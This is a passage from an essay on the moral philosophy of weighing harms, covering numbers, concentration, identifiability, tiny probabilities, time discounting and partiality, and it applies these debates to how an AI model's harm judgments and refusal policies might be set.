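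Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denied that the number of people saved matters in itself. He imagined having a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six a 50 percent chance, and he would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

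Taurek's argument starts with a case in which David owns the drug and is the one person who needs all of it. David may surely keep it. Taurek infers that a friend who owns the drug and cares about David may also give it to him. But if the five deaths were worse in a way that created a duty to save the five, merely liking David could not cancel that duty. Taurek concludes that no such duty exists. He imagines David answering the claim that five deaths are worse than one by asking, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose a life, as David would, but nobody would lose five times as much as he would.

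In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) challenged Taurek's step from David to the friend. Suppose Y can save either his own arm or a stranger's life. If Y may save his arm, Taurek's reasoning implies that a bystander may also save Y's arm and let the stranger die. Taurek accepts this, but most people won't. The natural objection is that Y may save the arm because it is his, while the bystander has nothing to lose. Parfit also held that giving everyone equal weight is why more people count for more.

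The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to show, without adding up harms, that numbers count. With one person on each side, a coin toss is fair. If a second person joins one side and the decision-maker still tosses a coin, the newcomer can complain that their presence made no difference. A defender of Taurek can answer that the newcomer did count, because they got the same 50 percent chance as everyone else. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* takes a position in between, accepting that numbers count but allowing a coin toss when the groups are nearly equal, such as 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001.

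Scanlon, Kamm and others favor limited aggregation, in which harms add up only if they are serious enough compared with what is at stake for others. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, defends a version of this view with two choices. One is between saving a young adult's life and preventing some number of cases of paraplegia, and the other is between saving the life and sparing some number of people a day's mild headache. He also reports a survey of 532 people about whether any number would be large enough to outweigh the life:

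| Can enough cases outweigh one death? | Theories that agree | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Paraplegia yes, headaches yes | Utilitarianism, and standard theories that give extra weight to the badly off | 4.1% |
| Paraplegia yes, headaches no | Limited aggregation | 63.9% |
| Paraplegia no, headaches no | Maximin (always help the worst off as much as possible) | 31.2% |

Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve warns that people interested in this debate were probably overrepresented.

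To decide which harms count, Voorhoeve imagines that the person facing the smaller harm gives their own interests as much weight as morality allows. That person could reasonably put avoiding paraplegia ahead of saving a stranger's life, but not avoiding a headache. Headaches therefore don't count against a death, however many there are.

Critics object that Voorhoeve's principle makes the ranking of two options depend on a third. Suppose losing a finger is serious enough to count against paraplegia but not against death. A thousand lost fingers might then outweigh one case of paraplegia. But if the decision-maker could also save a life, the fingers would no longer count, and preventing the paraplegia would rank above saving the fingers, although neither harm had changed. Voorhoeve defends the principle, but this dependence is a real problem for anyone who wants a model's choices to fit a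 single ranking.

None of these views supports psychophysical numbing, such as a response that rises with the logarithm of the number of victims. Under both utilitarianism and limited aggregation, a thousand cases of the same illness matter a thousand times as much as one. Under Taurek's view, the size of a group is irrelevant to whom we should save.

### How the harm is spread

Scanlon's contractualism judges an act by whether someone could reasonably reject the principle that permits it. Each person may object only on their own behalf, so the strongest individual complaint decides the matter. If one household would lose $10,000 and a million households would lose $1 each, the single household has the strongest complaint. A model that protects the single household, however many others would lose $1, could therefore be following a serious moral theory.

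Contractualists disagree about harms that are uncertain. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, imagined a virus that will kill a million children unless they get one of these vaccines, as Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes:

| Vaccine | What happens to the children | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All survive, each with one paralyzed leg | 0 |
| 2 | Each has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | 1,000 |
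| 3 | 999,000 stay healthy and 1,000 known children die | 1,000 |

An ex post contractualist compares complaints after the outcome. Some child will almost certainly die with Vaccine 2, and that child's complaint is stronger than a complaint about a paralyzed leg, so Vaccine 1 is better. Frick compares complaints ex ante, before anyone knows the outcome, and discounts each by the probability of the harm. Rüger illustrates this by valuing full health at 10, life with a paralyzed leg at 8 and death at 0. For each child, Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 and Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so Frick prefers Vaccine 2. But he prefers Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3, because with Vaccine 3 1,000 known children face certain death. He therefore treats identified and unidentified victims differently, even though the expected number of deaths is the same with Vaccines 2 and 3.

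The best argument for Frick's view is that each child would choose Vaccine 2 out of self-interest. Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, similarly argues for doing what is best in expectation for everybody, because helping a group can consist of many separate acts of helping one person.

Rüger's main objection uses a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will shoot either at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the 25 reinforced boxes, leaving those hostages disfigured with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If the person in the ordinary box is visibly Zeta, contractualists would spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is

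shots at the reinforced boxes: (1/26) × 10 + (25/26) × 9.5 ≈ 9.52

shot at the ordinary box: (25/26) × 10 ≈ 9.62

Frick's view now favors letting the one person die. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make that difference. Frick could reply that every hostage would prefer this gamble, but that probably won't satisfy someone who rejects sacrificing a life to prevent 25 smaller injuries.

Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, adds that Frick's answer can depend on the price of a medical test. If a cheap test would show which children a vaccine can't protect, Frick would treat those children as identified, but he would not if the test were very expensive.

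Other defenses of favoring identified people appeal to how risk is distributed. In one of Żuradzki's examples, Alice and one of four other women will die, and a rescuer can save either Alice or the unknown woman. The bioethicist Norman Daniels would see a reason to save Alice, because she faces certain death while each of the others has a 25 percent risk. Żuradzki replies that fairness about chances can also favor unidentified people. If all five people will otherwise die, saving an unknown one of the four gives each of them a 25 percent chance of survival, while saving the identified person gives them none. Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, explores a different argument, which Żuradzki summarizes as concentrating benefits and spreading harms. It applies when there is no fact about which of the four a rescue would have saved, so a rescue does each of them only a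 moderate good.

Zameska offers a newer defense in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, arguing that people who definitely exist and will bear a harm take priority over standpoints that may turn out to belong to no one.

These arguments do little to justify a model donating more because a child has a name and a life story. They concern who faces how much risk, or whether there is a definite victim at all. The millions of unnamed children in Raiyan's prompts are actual people who are already hungry, so their hunger is no less certain than a named child's.

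### Unlikely harms

Expected value extends the expected-harm calculation to benefits. In an example from *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives has a higher expected value than saving one life for certain.

Problems start when probabilities become tiny and the stakes enormous. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a 99.9 percent chance of ten years, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting any extra life is below one in 10²¹.

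Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of uncertain prospects must have one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless, which means that a tiny enough chance can always beat a sure thing if the prize is large enough.
- It is timid, which means that sometimes no increase in the prize, however large, justifies a slight drop in its probability.
- It is non-transitive, which means that its comparisons don't fit a single ranking.

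The same problem arises for harms. A reckless decision-maker would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a minuscule chance of vastly more.

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero. But a threshold is hard to defend, because many sensible precautions address small risks. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, points out that views which dismiss long-shot efforts to protect the distant future also tend to undermine the case for wearing a seatbelt, voting or building safer nuclear reactors. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge*, would stop using formal decision theory where it gives bad results.

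The paradox hardly affects ordinary requests. Even if a reply had a one-in-10²¹ chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected harm would be eight trillionths of a death. The theories diverge when the stakes are extreme, such as the loss of all future generations. A valve with a 1 or 10 percent chance of failing gives no comparable reason to abandon expected harm.

A popular model also has less excuse than a person for ignoring small risks. If a certain kind of reply has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a death and the model gives it in a million separate conversations, the chance of at least one death is

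1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

*Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) examines a difficulty for limited aggregation. A one-in-a-million risk of death might seem as trivial as a headache to each person who faces it, but across a large population it means that some people die. Someone who discounts each person's claim for its low probability before weighing it could ignore a risk that someone who looks at the resulting deaths would consider grave.

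Precaution is another alternative to expected value. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* describes a tradition that puts avoiding the worst outcome first, based on the maxim "Live to fight another day". In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein accepts that paying to prevent a small chance of disaster can be reasonable, like buying insurance. But in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that a strong rule against creating risks is useless as a guide, because inaction creates risks too. For example, if a model refuses to discuss household chemicals, someone may mix a dangerous combination that it could have warned them about.

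*The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) discusses the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's narrower version, which is harder to dismiss. Gardiner would focus on the worst case only when nobody has reliable probabilities, the possible outcomes include a catastrophe, and people have relatively little to gain from taking the risk. Hopster notes that scholars generally also require the threat to be realistic. These conditions could justify refusing detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, but not refusing whenever someone can imagine a disaster.

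### Later harms

In 1928 the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to give later enjoyments less weight just because they are later. In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit gave the example of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The delay does not reduce the child's injury. He also pointed out that, at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

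Economists separate pure time preference from other reasons for discounting with a formula named after Ramsey:

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The term δ covers pure time preference, and some economists also include in it the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit. If δ reflects only that chance and is 0.1 percent, η is 1.5 and growth is 2 percent, the discount rate is 3.1 percent a year.

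Economic growth, like interest, is a reason to discount money but not illness. If a thousand people will fall ill in 50 years and only the 0.1 percent annual discount applies, their illnesses count as much as 951 illnesses today. The full 3.1 percent would reduce that to 217.

The most serious defense of pure time preference is that treating all generations equally demands too much. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a generation without it might have to save an enormous share of its income, because its savings could benefit so many later people. He thought people could reasonably give their own generation more weight. Parfit replied that we can limit how much morality requires people to sacrifice without pretending that later harms are less bad. Arrow's argument is also weaker when the issue is causing harm, since the factory manager only has to fix a valve that would poison people,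 not give up half the factory's income for later generations.

### Sisters and strangers

Peter Singer's 1972 essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* makes the classic argument for impartiality. Someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer explains this by arguing that people should prevent something very bad when they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. This principle doesn't depend on distance, so it applies equally to a starving child thousands of miles away. Singer accepted that people once had a practical reason to favor those nearby, whose needs they could judge better, but argued that modern communication and transport had largely removed that reason.

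Bernard Williams thought that impartial theories misunderstand what it is to love someone. He discussed a man who can rescue either his wife or another person, but not both. In his view, the man has "one thought too many" if he first works out that morality permits him to save his wife, because her being his wife should be reason enough.

In 1982, Samuel Scheffler defined partiality more precisely with his "agent-centered prerogative", which allows people to give their own projects and commitments extra weight, up to a limit. If the limit were five times the usual weight, for example, someone could save a friend instead of five strangers but not instead of six. In later work, Scheffler argued that valuing a relationship for its own sake includes seeing it as a source of special responsibilities. He also took seriously the objection, made on behalf of outsiders, that these responsibilities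 direct extra help to people who already benefit from close relationships, while those without friends or rich relatives get less.

These defenses do more to justify helping someone close first than to justify harming someone distant. Parfit asked whether a government that expected nuclear tests to kill several people should move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that the dead would be foreigners. He thought the government's special relationship with its own citizens made no difference in that case. By the same reasoning, a manager may buy a water filter for a sister before buying one for a stranger, but can't excuse the leak on the grounds that only strangers drink from the stream. Physical distance alone has fewer defenders than family ties, although Kamm has argued that nearness can strengthen a duty to rescue.

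### Three possible standards for a model

One standard for a model's harm judgments is what people say on average. Another is what people would say after comparing cases and hearing objections. A third is an explicit norm, such as minimizing total expected harm. They often agree, so the useful cases are those where they don't:

| Case | Average judgment | Judgment on reflection | Total expected harm |
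|---|---|---|---|
| Saving 2,000 or 200,000 birds | Nearly the same payment | Probably a much larger payment for 200,000 | 100 times the value, if all birds count equally |
| One death or any number of mild headaches | Probably prevent the death | Prevent the death, for most philosophy respondents | Prevent the headaches if there are enough |
| 100 deaths now or 200 in 25 years | Prevent the 100 | Unclear, but probably the 200 if they are certain | Prevent the 200 |
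| One's own child or a stranger's | Save one's own | Save one's own, for most people | No difference |

Desvousges and colleagues' bird study provides the clearest argument against using people's average judgment as the standard. Few people who saw the study's questions side by side would defend offering nearly the same amount to save very different numbers of birds. Average judgment also changes with the format of the question, so a developer who adopted it would still have to choose which format's answers to copy.

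The headache case is a problem for the explicit norm. Almost all of Voorhoeve's respondents had probably thought about aggregation before, and about 95 percent still denied that any number of headaches could outweigh a death. That judgment could be mistaken, but unlike scope insensitivity, which often disappears when people compare the options, it persists.

People may also reject simple addition when they divide benefits. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, had online participants choose the best compromise between three groups, each of which would gain something such as a shorter wait for a medical appointment. The researchers compared the utilitarian sum of the gains with the Nash product, which multiplies them and so favors more even divisions. For example, gains of 1, 101 and 101 have a larger sum than three gains of 51:

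1 + 101 + 101 = 203, compared with 51 + 51 + 51 = 153

1 × 101 × 101 = 10,201, compared with 51 × 51 × 51 = 132,651

When one option had the larger sum of benefits and another had the larger product, people strongly preferred the one with the larger product. The language models' choices differed from people's in important ways, though these models are now old. That difference is a failure if models should match average human judgment, but if the goal is to maximize total benefit, a model that chose the larger sum would be right and the participants wrong.

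Judgment on reflection handles the bird and headache cases best. Voorhoeve uses reflective equilibrium, a method of finding principles that explain people's most confident judgments and fit their other moral beliefs. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the less convincing one is revised. Researchers could approximate this by showing people their conflicting answers, giving them the main arguments and letting them change their minds. But people might still disagree afterwards, and reflection can have odd results. People whom Small and colleagues taught about the identifiable victim effect gave less to the girl and hardly any more to the millions.

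An explicit norm is easier to test and makes a model more predictable, but someone has to choose it. A reasonable compromise is to use expected harm where people accept it on reflection, such as when comparing different numbers of the same injury at ordinary probabilities. No formula is as uncontroversial for duties to family, tiny chances of vast harm, or trade-offs between minor and grave harms, so developers should state how they chose to handle these cases.

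### Advice, allocation and refusal

The right response to closeness also depends on the model's job. Suppose a user can afford one water filter and asks whether to give it to a sister or to a neighbor who needs it more. A good adviser can mention the neighbor's greater need and still respect the user's loyalty. The model can do this without valuing the sister's welfare above the neighbor's, and without settling the dispute between Singer and Williams over partiality. An adviser can also respect a user's choice to give less weight to their own future, but has much less reason to do so when other people will bear the harm.

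A model that a public agency uses to decide which leaking plant to repair first should be closer to impartial. Even Taurek, who would let the private owner of a lifesaving drug use it to save a friend, denies that an army doctor may give the army's supply to a foreign friend instead of five soldiers. The doctor's role creates obligations that friendship can't cancel. It also limits whom the doctor serves, so impartiality within a role doesn't always mean treating everyone alike.

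Public agencies also have good reason to consider how many people they can save. Suppose six people know that five of them will be in danger together and one alone, and that only one group can be saved, but they don't know who will be alone. A rule of saving the larger group gives each person a five-in-six chance of survival, while a coin toss gives each one in two. All six would have reason to prefer the rule, whether or not they think harms to different people add up. Żuradzki likewise considers it controversial for public officials to let more people die just because they know who some of the people they would save instead are.

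When a model decides whether to refuse, it effectively sets a policy for many users. A user may ask for help hiding a brother's dangerous factory out of love for him, but that love gives the people downstream no reason to accept the risk. The model should therefore give potential victims the same weight no matter who is asking.

| Feature | Widely accepted | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | More victims of the same harm make an outcome worse, and a public agency should usually save more people | Whether numbers matter in themselves, and whether many minor harms can outweigh a grave one |
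| Concentration | The same financial loss can hurt more when one household bears all of it | Whether the strongest individual complaint should outweigh a larger total |
| Identification | A name or photograph alone doesn't make a harm worse | Whether known victims have a stronger claim than people who each face a small risk |
| Probability | A more likely harm deserves more weight, other things being equal | How to treat tiny chances of vast harm, and when to focus on the worst case |
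| Delay | Uncertainty can justify giving a later harm less weight, and economic growth can do so for financial losses | Whether delay alone ever justifies it |
| Closeness | People may show some favor to family and friends when helping, but officials may not when using public resources | How much favor is permissible, whether it is a duty, and whether physical distance matters |
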